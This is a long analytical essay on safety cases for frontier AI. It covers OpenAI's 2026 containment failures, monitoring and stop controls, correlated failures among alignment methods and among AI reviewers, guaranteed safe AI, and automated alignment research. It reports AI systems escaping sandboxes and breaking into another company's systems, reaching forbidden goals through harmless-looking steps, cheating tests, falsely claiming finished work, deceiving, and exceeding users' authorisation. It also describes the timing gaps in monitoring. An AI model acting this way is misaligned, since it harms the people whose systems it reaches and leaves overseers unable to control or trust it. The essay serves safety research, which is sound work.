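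A second assumption was that permitted actions would add up to a permitted result. OpenAI's controls mostly judged actions one at a time, and the model sometimes reached a forbidden goal through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. It also wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be low in severity.

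This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI dealt with the failures it had seen, although a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. OpenAI argues that limited, monitored use allowed it to find the problems before more people had access. This approach works best when the company can undo any damage. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already read the result and used it in their own work, which was harmless in this case.

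In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation, and has its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools.

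Help Net Security reports that, as of August, OpenAI aimed for its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem coming to light. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. These targets allow up to an hour before a pause, about as long as the earlier model had needed to get out. Help Net Security also reports that the monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

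About a month later, isolation failed again. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November document, dates the failure to 20 September, when a model in training used a gap in the network settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, without relying on each research project to provide its own switch. Noticing a problem and deciding to act now take longer than stopping the model.

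Another assumption still in use is that tests on smaller models can show how larger ones will behave. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to study behaviour and check its safeguards. This was a sensible precaution, but the long-running model had already shown that a new ability can bring behaviour that tests on less capable models miss.

These reports can't be used to rank developers by safety, because a company that monitors more will find more problems. But they are strong evidence against any safety case that assumes the model will stay isolated. A developer that relies on a sandbox now needs to explain what would happen if the model got out.

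### How OpenAI proposes to argue

The September guidelines organise the argument around alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Chinese for "OpenAI issues AI training safety guidelines") describes how a safety case is reviewed. After a team writes its case, someone from another team writes a dissent that identifies any holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The first team has to respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The company should also have a plan to pause every affected run if a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, is discovered later. IT之家's *OpenAI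 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance to grade or train other models.

Haddon-Cave found no such dissent in the Nimrod's safety case, where nearly everyone assumed that the aircraft was safe. A written dissent also gives later investigators a record of what people knew. But the dissent's author and all the reviewers with a veto work for a company that loses time and money when a run stops. OpenAI tries to counter this by making senior leaders answerable for the safety case in their performance reviews. How well that works will depend on whether the company rewards someone who stops a run that would have been fine.

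Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that even a complete list of risks and safeguards would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, though he would still like OpenAI to carry out all of it. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes the same complaint about plans that list worrying scenarios and watch for early signs of each. MIRI expects frontier AI to produce some outcomes that nobody could have listed, and wants developers to estimate the total risk and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits.

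Nobody has a good method for estimating that total. Still, a developer that adds up only its listed risks in effect treats the rest as zero, and the experiments with the car that would not start showed how easily people do this. Even a rough allowance for unlisted failures would be better, and OpenAI could base a first one on the incidents of 2026.

There was also evidence that month that tests can stop a release. Mowshowitz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. The company hopes to train new models from the same base. That is a normal way to fix a product, but it makes a later pass weaker evidence of safety. If the tests miss one unsafe model in ten, and a developer produces ten unsafe candidates, there is a 65% chance that at least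 one will pass. A safety case should therefore report how many earlier candidates failed.

In November OpenAI brought in four outside organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the work planned by one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' safeguards.
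2. Demanding tests do not provoke it to do so.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about doing so, people could detect the reasoning.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, testers might mistake subversion for an ordinary error, and records of internal use could fail to show misbehavior. The first claim depends less on the fourth, because assessors can examine the training tasks and their grading without trusting what the model says. If the first claim failed, that would also cast doubt on the other three.

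Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but considers it less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

None of these procedures can replace a willingness to act on bad news. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each major launch. He later resigned, and Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying that the companies building this technology "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson argued that particular rules or new laws would not be enough and that the companies' culture has to change. His resignation doesn't show that any particular report was wrong, but he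 knew better than most people how OpenAI wrote them.

OpenAI has since proposed requiring similar arguments from other developers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026; Greek for "OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") reports that the company wants developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each of a series of capability limits. For the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model does.

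OpenAI would largely use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits at which a developer needs a new safety case. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous without reaching the next limit. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other tests, which would have to detect such changes.

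### Guarding the model or making it safe

If nobody can understand a component well enough to trust it, Bloomfield and Rushby advise engineers to rely instead on a guard around it, a simpler system that checks the component's behaviour and that engineers can understand thoroughly. The guard enforces what they call a viability domain, a range of conditions within which the whole system stays safe. Operators can tell a good deal about a nuclear reactor from a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without modelling every detail of the core. Similarly, a guard on a chemical plant could close a valve at a set pressure, regardless of why an AI controller had let the pressure rise.

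In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found no company or national framework that mentioned such designs, apart from work on "guaranteed safe" AI. Developers tested their models with weak methods and then adjusted the same models, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". A second model, built differently, could also check the first. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this increases safety, but nobody can say by how much, so it adds less to confidence.

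OpenAI has since moved partway towards using guards. A network boundary and a central stop control are ordinary engineering that people can inspect and test. But much of its monitoring consists of trained classifiers and automated investigators, which share some of the opacity of the model they monitor.

The strongest reason to work on the model itself is that guards suit some tasks much better than others. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend them where checking a result is easier than producing it. Checking a pressure is easy, but deciding whether a week of an agent's work on a large program did what its owner wanted may take as much skill as the work itself. A tight boundary also makes a model less useful, since most customers want an agent that can reach their files, email and the internet. OpenAI accepts this in its November account, where it says it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring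 during training, and increasingly on alignment as a model gains access.

A well-aligned model also makes any guard more effective. In the sandbox example, a persistent model makes a thousand attempts to escape, while a model that stops when it meets a restriction makes only one. Better training could therefore reduce the chance of escape from 63% to 0.1% without any change to the sandbox.

But that estimate is only as reliable as the evidence that the training worked, which is the evidence Bloomfield and Rushby trust least. According to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

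During training, a model can do without access to the outside world, so the case for relying on guards first is convincing. A model in wide use needs both kinds of protection, and a developer can't yet claim high confidence in either. The practical remedy is to give the model only the access each task requires, so that it does less harm if both protections fail.

### Do alignment methods fail together?

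OpenAI describes its safeguards as defence in depth, meaning multiple layers of protection. In 2025, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examined how much protection such layers add when all of them are methods of aligning AI. If ten methods each have a 0.1 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻¹⁰. If the failures are fully correlated, the probability is 0.1, so ten methods are no safer than one. The actual probability should lie between these two values, which differ by a factor of a billion.

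Dung and Mai judged whether each of seven alignment methods was vulnerable to each of seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a method might not keep a system safe. The cheapest methods shared most of their failure modes. Developers who are short of time and money will tend to choose those methods, and could end up with several layers of protection against the same few problems.

The 49 entries are expert judgements, and nobody measured how often the methods fail. Two methods that share one common failure mode may fail together far more often than two that share five unlikely ones. The number of shared failure modes also depends on how the analyst divides the problems, since splitting one failure mode into two makes the methods that share it look more alike. The table is a good guide to which combinations of methods deserve suspicion, but it provides no basis for multiplying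 their failure probabilities.

OpenAI's long-running model is one real case to compare with these judgements, though only part of it concerns alignment methods. Task length was a common cause that affected all three safeguards. In long tasks the model retained its instructions less well, which weakened its alignment. It also had time for many more attempts, which weakened the sandbox, and it could spread a forbidden goal over many steps, which made checks on single actions less useful. A developer that had tested each safeguard on short tasks and then multiplied their failure rates would have missed this common cause.

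Researchers could replace some of the judgements with measurements. They could train small models to have known faults, apply several alignment methods to each, and count how often two methods fail on the same model, much as Knight and Leveson counted joint failures among their 27 programs. The results might not hold for frontier models, but they would show whether the methods that look alike in the table fail together.

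### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach called "guaranteed safe AI", which aims for quantitative guarantees based on a formal safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification defines mathematically what must not happen, the world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the verifier checks that the actions satisfy the specification within that model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a related programme called Safeguarded AI.

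For a hypothetical AI system that controls a chemical reactor, the specification might require that the chance of the pressure exceeding 50 bar in a year be at most one in a billion. The world model would describe the reactions, valves and sensors. If the verifier accepts the controller's plan, people don't have to understand the neural network that produced it. This is the approach's main attraction, since nobody can yet explain in detail how such a network works.

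The risk is then that the world model is wrong. If it omits a reaction that occurs when the coolant is contaminated, the vessel can burst even though the proof is correct. As with any safety argument, the chance of harm from such a gap sets a floor on the total risk. If the proved limit is 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1% chance that the model has left something important out and a 1% chance of harm if it has, the total risk is about 10⁻⁴. Proving a smaller limit would barely reduce it. The specification can also be incomplete, for example if it limits the pressure but doesn't rule out a toxic leak.

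Bloomfield and Rushby have a related objection. Guaranteed safe AI addresses three of the eight steps in their account of critical engineering: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system. They acknowledge that the other steps may be implicit, but those include searching for hazards, checking that the requirements cover them, and making the overall safety case, which they regard as the most difficult and failure-prone steps.

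Supporters have several good replies. A world model can allow for a wide range of possible behaviour instead of being exact. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, for example, set an unknown reaction rate at its upper limit. The plant can compare its measurements with the model while it runs, and switch to a simple backup controller when they disagree. People can read and criticise a written model, which they can't do with the knowledge inside a neural network. Engineers can also change the system's surroundings to suit the model, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, because a fenced reactor with a few known inputs is much easier to describe than an open street.

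All of these replies work better for a reactor than for a general assistant. The assistant's world model would have to cover other people's software, the law, and what users will do with its answers, and "harm" would need a mathematical definition that works in all of those settings. Wide allowances in the model don't help much either, because a model that permits almost any outcome can't be used to prove that an action is safe.

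The safeguards that OpenAI described in 2026 rely on training, testing, isolation and monitoring, and include no proof of this kind. Isolation would be a natural place to try one, because "no message leaves this network" is a far simpler specification than "the model does no harm", and programmers have already proved properties of software such as compilers. The proof would need to cover the real network's settings, since the model that gained internet access in September did so through a gap in them. The studies of verified software also found most of the remaining faults where a proved program interacted with its surroundings.

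## When AI systems supply the safety evidence

A developer that wanted to prove that no message can leave a network would now probably ask an AI system to write much of the proof. This would be an example of AI-backed assurance, in which AI systems supply part of the evidence, the argument or the checking. How far people can trust it depends largely on how much they can check without relying on an AI system's judgement.

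| Form | How people can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A small, trusted program verifies every step | Whether the theorem covers what people need and matches the real system |
| Experiment run by AI | People repeat it, or test the result on data the AI never used | Whether the measurement captures the property that matters |
| AI review of other AI work | People plant known flaws and count how many the reviewers find | Whether real flaws resemble the planted ones |
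| Overall safety judgement | People wait to see whether the system causes harm | Nearly everything, at the time of the decision |

The forms overlap in practice. An AI system that runs an experiment also chooses the test cases and decides how to describe the results, so even a task that looks mechanical involves some judgement.

### Errors without sabotage

Some AI researchers hope to hand over more and more of the work of aligning future systems to AI agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examine a version of this plan in which today's agents study the next, more capable generation, which then studies the one after it. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that the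 agents doing the research are not sabotaging it. It argues that the plan could still fail:

1. The assessment has to be well calibrated as well as reassuring.
2. Making it involves tasks with no clear standard of success, on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a test result implies about behaviour that nobody can safely observe. Another is combining many pieces of evidence whose errors are linked.
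3. Agents that learn from people's feedback on such tasks will learn people's mistakes too, and human reviewers will tend to approve the results.
4. Errors in the agents' work will be harder to spot than errors in human work.
5. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Here a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone had found the mistake.

The second premise matters most because it means an assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, so if the theory is wrong, they all lose their value.

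Bowkis and colleagues have weaker evidence for undetected errors. They cite developers' own reports that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that AI work contains serious errors, but somebody caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

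The fifth premise is too strong as a general rule. OpenAI learned a lot when its long-running model left its sandbox during limited internal use, and nobody was hurt. But a developer can learn this way only from failures that appear early and do little damage. A scheming system would have a reason to behave well until it could do more damage.

If people can't grade the work reliably, developers need another way to train agents to do it. They could train agents on related tasks that are easier to grade and hope the skill carries over, but they would have to grade the hard task to confirm that it had. They could also break the hard task into parts that people can judge, but Bowkis and colleagues object that existing methods for doing this have no good way to recombine the parts when their errors are linked.

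### Would people miss more of them?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones, and the reasons are not equally good.

First, training rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 50 and miss 50. If training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors, reviewers will find only about 10 of the remaining 55. Their success rate drops from 50% to 17%, although slightly fewer errors get past them. Reviewers therefore have reason not to relax when they find few errors. At these catch rates, more errors would get through than before only if training also created more than five new subtle ones.

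AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that the researchers were looking for scheming. Reviewers used to human work may never look at the file name, but anyone who does will see the problem at once because they wouldn't make that mistake themselves. Strange errors are therefore also a reason to expect people and AI systems to review better together than either would alone.

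A more practical worry is that AI systems may produce more research than people can check. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior software practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. They describe the same problem in ordinary engineering, where AI systems produce code faster than people can review it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers limit the volume by having agents condense a large body of work into a few new studies that people have time to check.

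Another reason is that future safety arguments may use concepts no person can follow. This is speculative, and a decision-maker could refuse to rely on such an argument, but refusing would have serious drawbacks if no other argument were available.

The remaining reason, and the best supported, is that agents share training data, training methods and often the same underlying model, so their errors are likely to coincide.

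### Ten reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose ten AI systems review a safety case that contains a serious flaw. There is a 5% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot common to all ten, and then they all miss it. Otherwise each misses it 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that any one reviewer misses the flaw is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%,

and the chance that all ten miss it is

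0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10¹⁰ ≈ 5%.

Someone who knew only the individual miss rate and assumed that misses were independent would calculate 0.145¹⁰, or about 4 in a billion, when the real figure is about 12 million times higher.

A second reviewer lowers the chance of missing the flaw from 14.5% to 6%, and a third lowers it to 5.1%. The other seven together lower it by only another tenth of a percentage point.

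The review is still useful. If the safety case had a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw before the review, and the reviewers never object to a sound case, ten approvals lower that chance to about 1.2%. If we assumed that the reviewers' errors were independent, the chance would appear to fall to one in a billion.

Blind spots shared by reviewers are easier to find than faults shared by cooling pumps, because reviewers can examine a hundred test cases in an afternoon. If someone planted 100 different flaws, about five would get past all ten reviewers, and the chance that at least one would is over 99%. If the reviewers were independent, almost certainly none would. The weakness of this test is that somebody has to think of the flaws, and people or AI systems with the same blind spot as the reviewers won't plant any flaws in it.

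### How often language models make the same mistakes

The figure of 5% is invented, but researchers have measured how often real models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The random baseline exaggerates the gap, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also cluster on them. But more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

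*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) later tested nine models from seven families as judges. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, though the expected number was less than one if their errors were independent.

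Such studies often convert the overlap into a number of "effective votes". For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The effective number of independent judges in a panel of nine falls from nine when their judgments are uncorrelated to one when they are perfectly correlated. However many judges there are, this number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their judgments.

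| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The invented reviewers above | 10 | 0.31 | 2.6 |

The two middle rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models judged which of two responses was better. On one set of questions, the three frontier models were right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes.

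Effective votes are useful as a warning but unreliable for calculating risk. Raising the invented reviewers' miss rate of 14.5% to the power of 2.6 gives 0.6%, but the true chance that all ten miss the flaw is 5%. An average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. When Hossain and colleagues altered a fifth of their reference answers so that one vulnerable group would often be wrong, the panel's majority decisions became less reliable, yet its measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, making the panel look more independent.

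Part of the overlap arises because some questions are hard for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts for programs. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli also estimated that ten people would supply four to six effective votes on the same tasks, so people share blind spots too, but apparently fewer than these models do.

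All these studies used short questions with known answers. Nobody knows whether models overlap more or less when they review a long safety case, but a small early experiment suggests what they might miss. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to find objections to claims in two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beams and one for a drone's battery. The model fully identified more than half of the objections that human analysts had listed and missed fewer than 15% entirely. It also suggested some that the analysts had overlooked, such as birds attacking the drone. But it had trouble with objections to unstated assumptions, such as the assumption that a protection system was monitoring the right signal. Current models may do much better. The experiment is worth repeating with several of them to see which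 objections they all miss, because unstated assumptions were a major cause of the Fukushima and Therac-25 accidents.

### Are the models well calibrated?

Agreement among models is a kind of confidence, and in Kohli's data it was poorly calibrated. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Unanimity therefore seemed to justify odds of several thousand to one, when the actual odds of being right were about ten to one. The people who gave very long odds in the psychologists' experiments were overconfident in much the same way.

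Some of Kohli's "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions, since the correct answer was simply the one most people chose. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step slightly increased their overlap.

Kohli cites work by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models acting as judges were poorly calibrated on items where people disagree. These items most resemble an overall safety judgement. A developer that wants to use a model's stated probabilities should therefore score the model on test questions first, as Cooke did with human experts.

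### What the successes verify

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the best evidence so far for automated alignment research, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten alignment failures to work on, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, trained a model and measured the results on public benchmarks.

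The AI agents found methods that reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results.

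This answers part of the argument about persuasive errors. A benchmark score decided whether a method worked, so an agent couldn't gain anything by writing a convincing report about a bad one. The extra tests also make it less likely that the methods only suited the original benchmarks. But the experiment can't show whether those benchmarks measure the kind of deception that would matter in a much more capable system. If they don't, a held-out benchmark with the same flaw wouldn't reveal it.

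Ten successes out of ten is also a small sample. Even if the ten alignment failures had been chosen at random, the result would be compatible with agents being unable to mitigate up to 26% of such failures. They were not chosen at random, because the researchers needed failures that somebody already knew how to measure. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), has a broader title than the paper, which more accurately describes the failures as "well-characterized".

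In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, making particular systems more aligned, and conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. The Anthropic study is good evidence about the first two. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest for the third, so their paper conflicts with the Anthropic study less than the two titles suggest.

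A larger experiment suggests that reading AI-written papers is not enough to check them. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 AI agents that spent 12 weeks choosing questions, running studies and criticising one another's work. In a blind comparison, their papers scored higher than recent human ones for rigour and for how well their claims matched their evidence. But when the agents reviewed only the text, they often missed errors in their experimental code. Running the code and data revealed flaws they had missed. A high score for rigour is therefore much weaker evidence of sound research if the graders only read the papers.

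**Machine-checked proofs** come closest to evidence that people can accept from a source they don't trust. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI systems have written convincing but false proofs, but a proof assistant would reject these, whoever wrote them. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the proof assistant Lean checked its proofs.

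People had translated those problems into Lean by hand, and a safety engineer would have to guard this step. If an AI system writes both the theorem and the proof, it might prove only that an approved program never sends data out of a network, when people needed to know that no program does. The proof would be valid but the network could still leak, much as the correct proof about the Wi-Fi handshake covered too little. Someone therefore has to read the theorem and its assumptions. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so people can check a large amount of AI work by reading a small part of it, to a greater degree than with any other form of AI-backed assurance.

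### Choosing reviewers that differ

Using models from different companies does little to reduce shared blind spots. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between models from the same provider. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

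Mixing strong and weak models made the votes more independent but did not always improve accuracy. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On one set of questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three frontier models alone. On a set about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68%. Li and colleagues found a cheaper method for panels of five or seven judges. They replaced at most two strong but redundant judges with weaker ones, which made the panels more diverse and slightly more accurate.

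A safety review shouldn't be decided by majority vote, because one reviewer who finds a real flaw should be enough to stop the process. Suppose a developer replaces one of the ten hypothetical reviewers with a person who misses 40% of all flaws, many more than the others do, but doesn't have their common blind spot. The chance that everyone misses the flaw falls from 5% to 2%, whereas adding an eleventh copy of the original reviewers would have left it at 5%. Letting one objection stop the process does cause more false alarms, which somebody has to investigate.

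For the same reason, different kinds of evidence are better than more opinions of the same kind. Running the code, repeating the experiment and checking a proof can each expose a flaw that every reader overlooked. The value of a second check depends on whether it would fail for the same reason as the first, as with the alignment methods that Dung and Mai compared.

### Guardrails that don't depend on the assessment

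A developer can also assume that its assessment may be wrong and put a guard around the model, so that a mistake does less harm. Bosch and colleagues list such containment among four ways organisations come to trust software that involves AI.

The guard must be developed independently. If an AI system writes the guard, its specification and its tests, one misunderstanding can get into all three, and the guard will pass every test despite the error. Separate copies of one model are likely to share the misunderstanding, because they have even more in common than the students whose programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. People should at least write the specification and choose some of the tests themselves. Adding a guard also doesn't change the judgement of whether the model itself is safe, so a developer shouldn't count a well-guarded model's good behaviour as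 proof that it could do without the guard.

### Testing whether people understand

Both remedies still need people who understand what they are approving. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry that AI companies are losing such people. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. Under that report's definition, a person supervises and approves the result but doesn't have to understand it.

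Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and spends about ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer. At least one of them must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the process. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers don't know. If the group fails, the company has to pause releases that depend on the work until the gap is closed, and repeated failures can force it to withdraw earlier releases.

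The auditors would examine only a sample. If people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If the share is 5%, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. These figures hold only if the auditors draw each piece of work at random from the whole company. Suppose the failures all come from one team in four, and the auditors save time by examining several pieces of work from each of only four teams. Their chance of finding a failure is then 68%, however many pieces they examine.

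The larger limitation is that people can understand a piece of work thoroughly and still be wrong about it. Castle Bravo's designers could have explained their bomb in detail, including their mistaken assumption about lithium-7. Comprehension audits protect against work that nobody has thought about, but they offer less protection against an assumption that everyone accepts, unless the auditor questions it. Bodkin and colleagues also collected more evidence about the problem than about the remedy. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human review comments per line have declined.

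*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the people who decide whether to train or release a system. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. An AI system can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody understands.

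The method has two parts. In an "Understanding Basis", the team shows that its argument is consistent, rests on evidence and fits what outsiders know. It also lists the argument's simplifications and explains why each is close enough to the truth for this decision. The decision-maker then makes a "Personal Understanding Statement" about the decision, the team's framing of it, the system in its setting and the safety argument. The decision-maker must be able to explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise each of these. The statement also records what the decision-maker does not understand and whether that matters.

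Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence. They found that looking for weak points in their own understanding led them to change the system's design and the safety argument as well as the documents. That is encouraging, but they played the roles themselves, and one of them, Bloomfield, helped create the framework that the method extends.

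They also wrote tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so there is no evidence that people who pass make better decisions. In a simple first trial, researchers could give a group of managers the tests and then a safety case with planted flaws, with no AI help for either, and see whether those who did well on the tests found more of the flaws.
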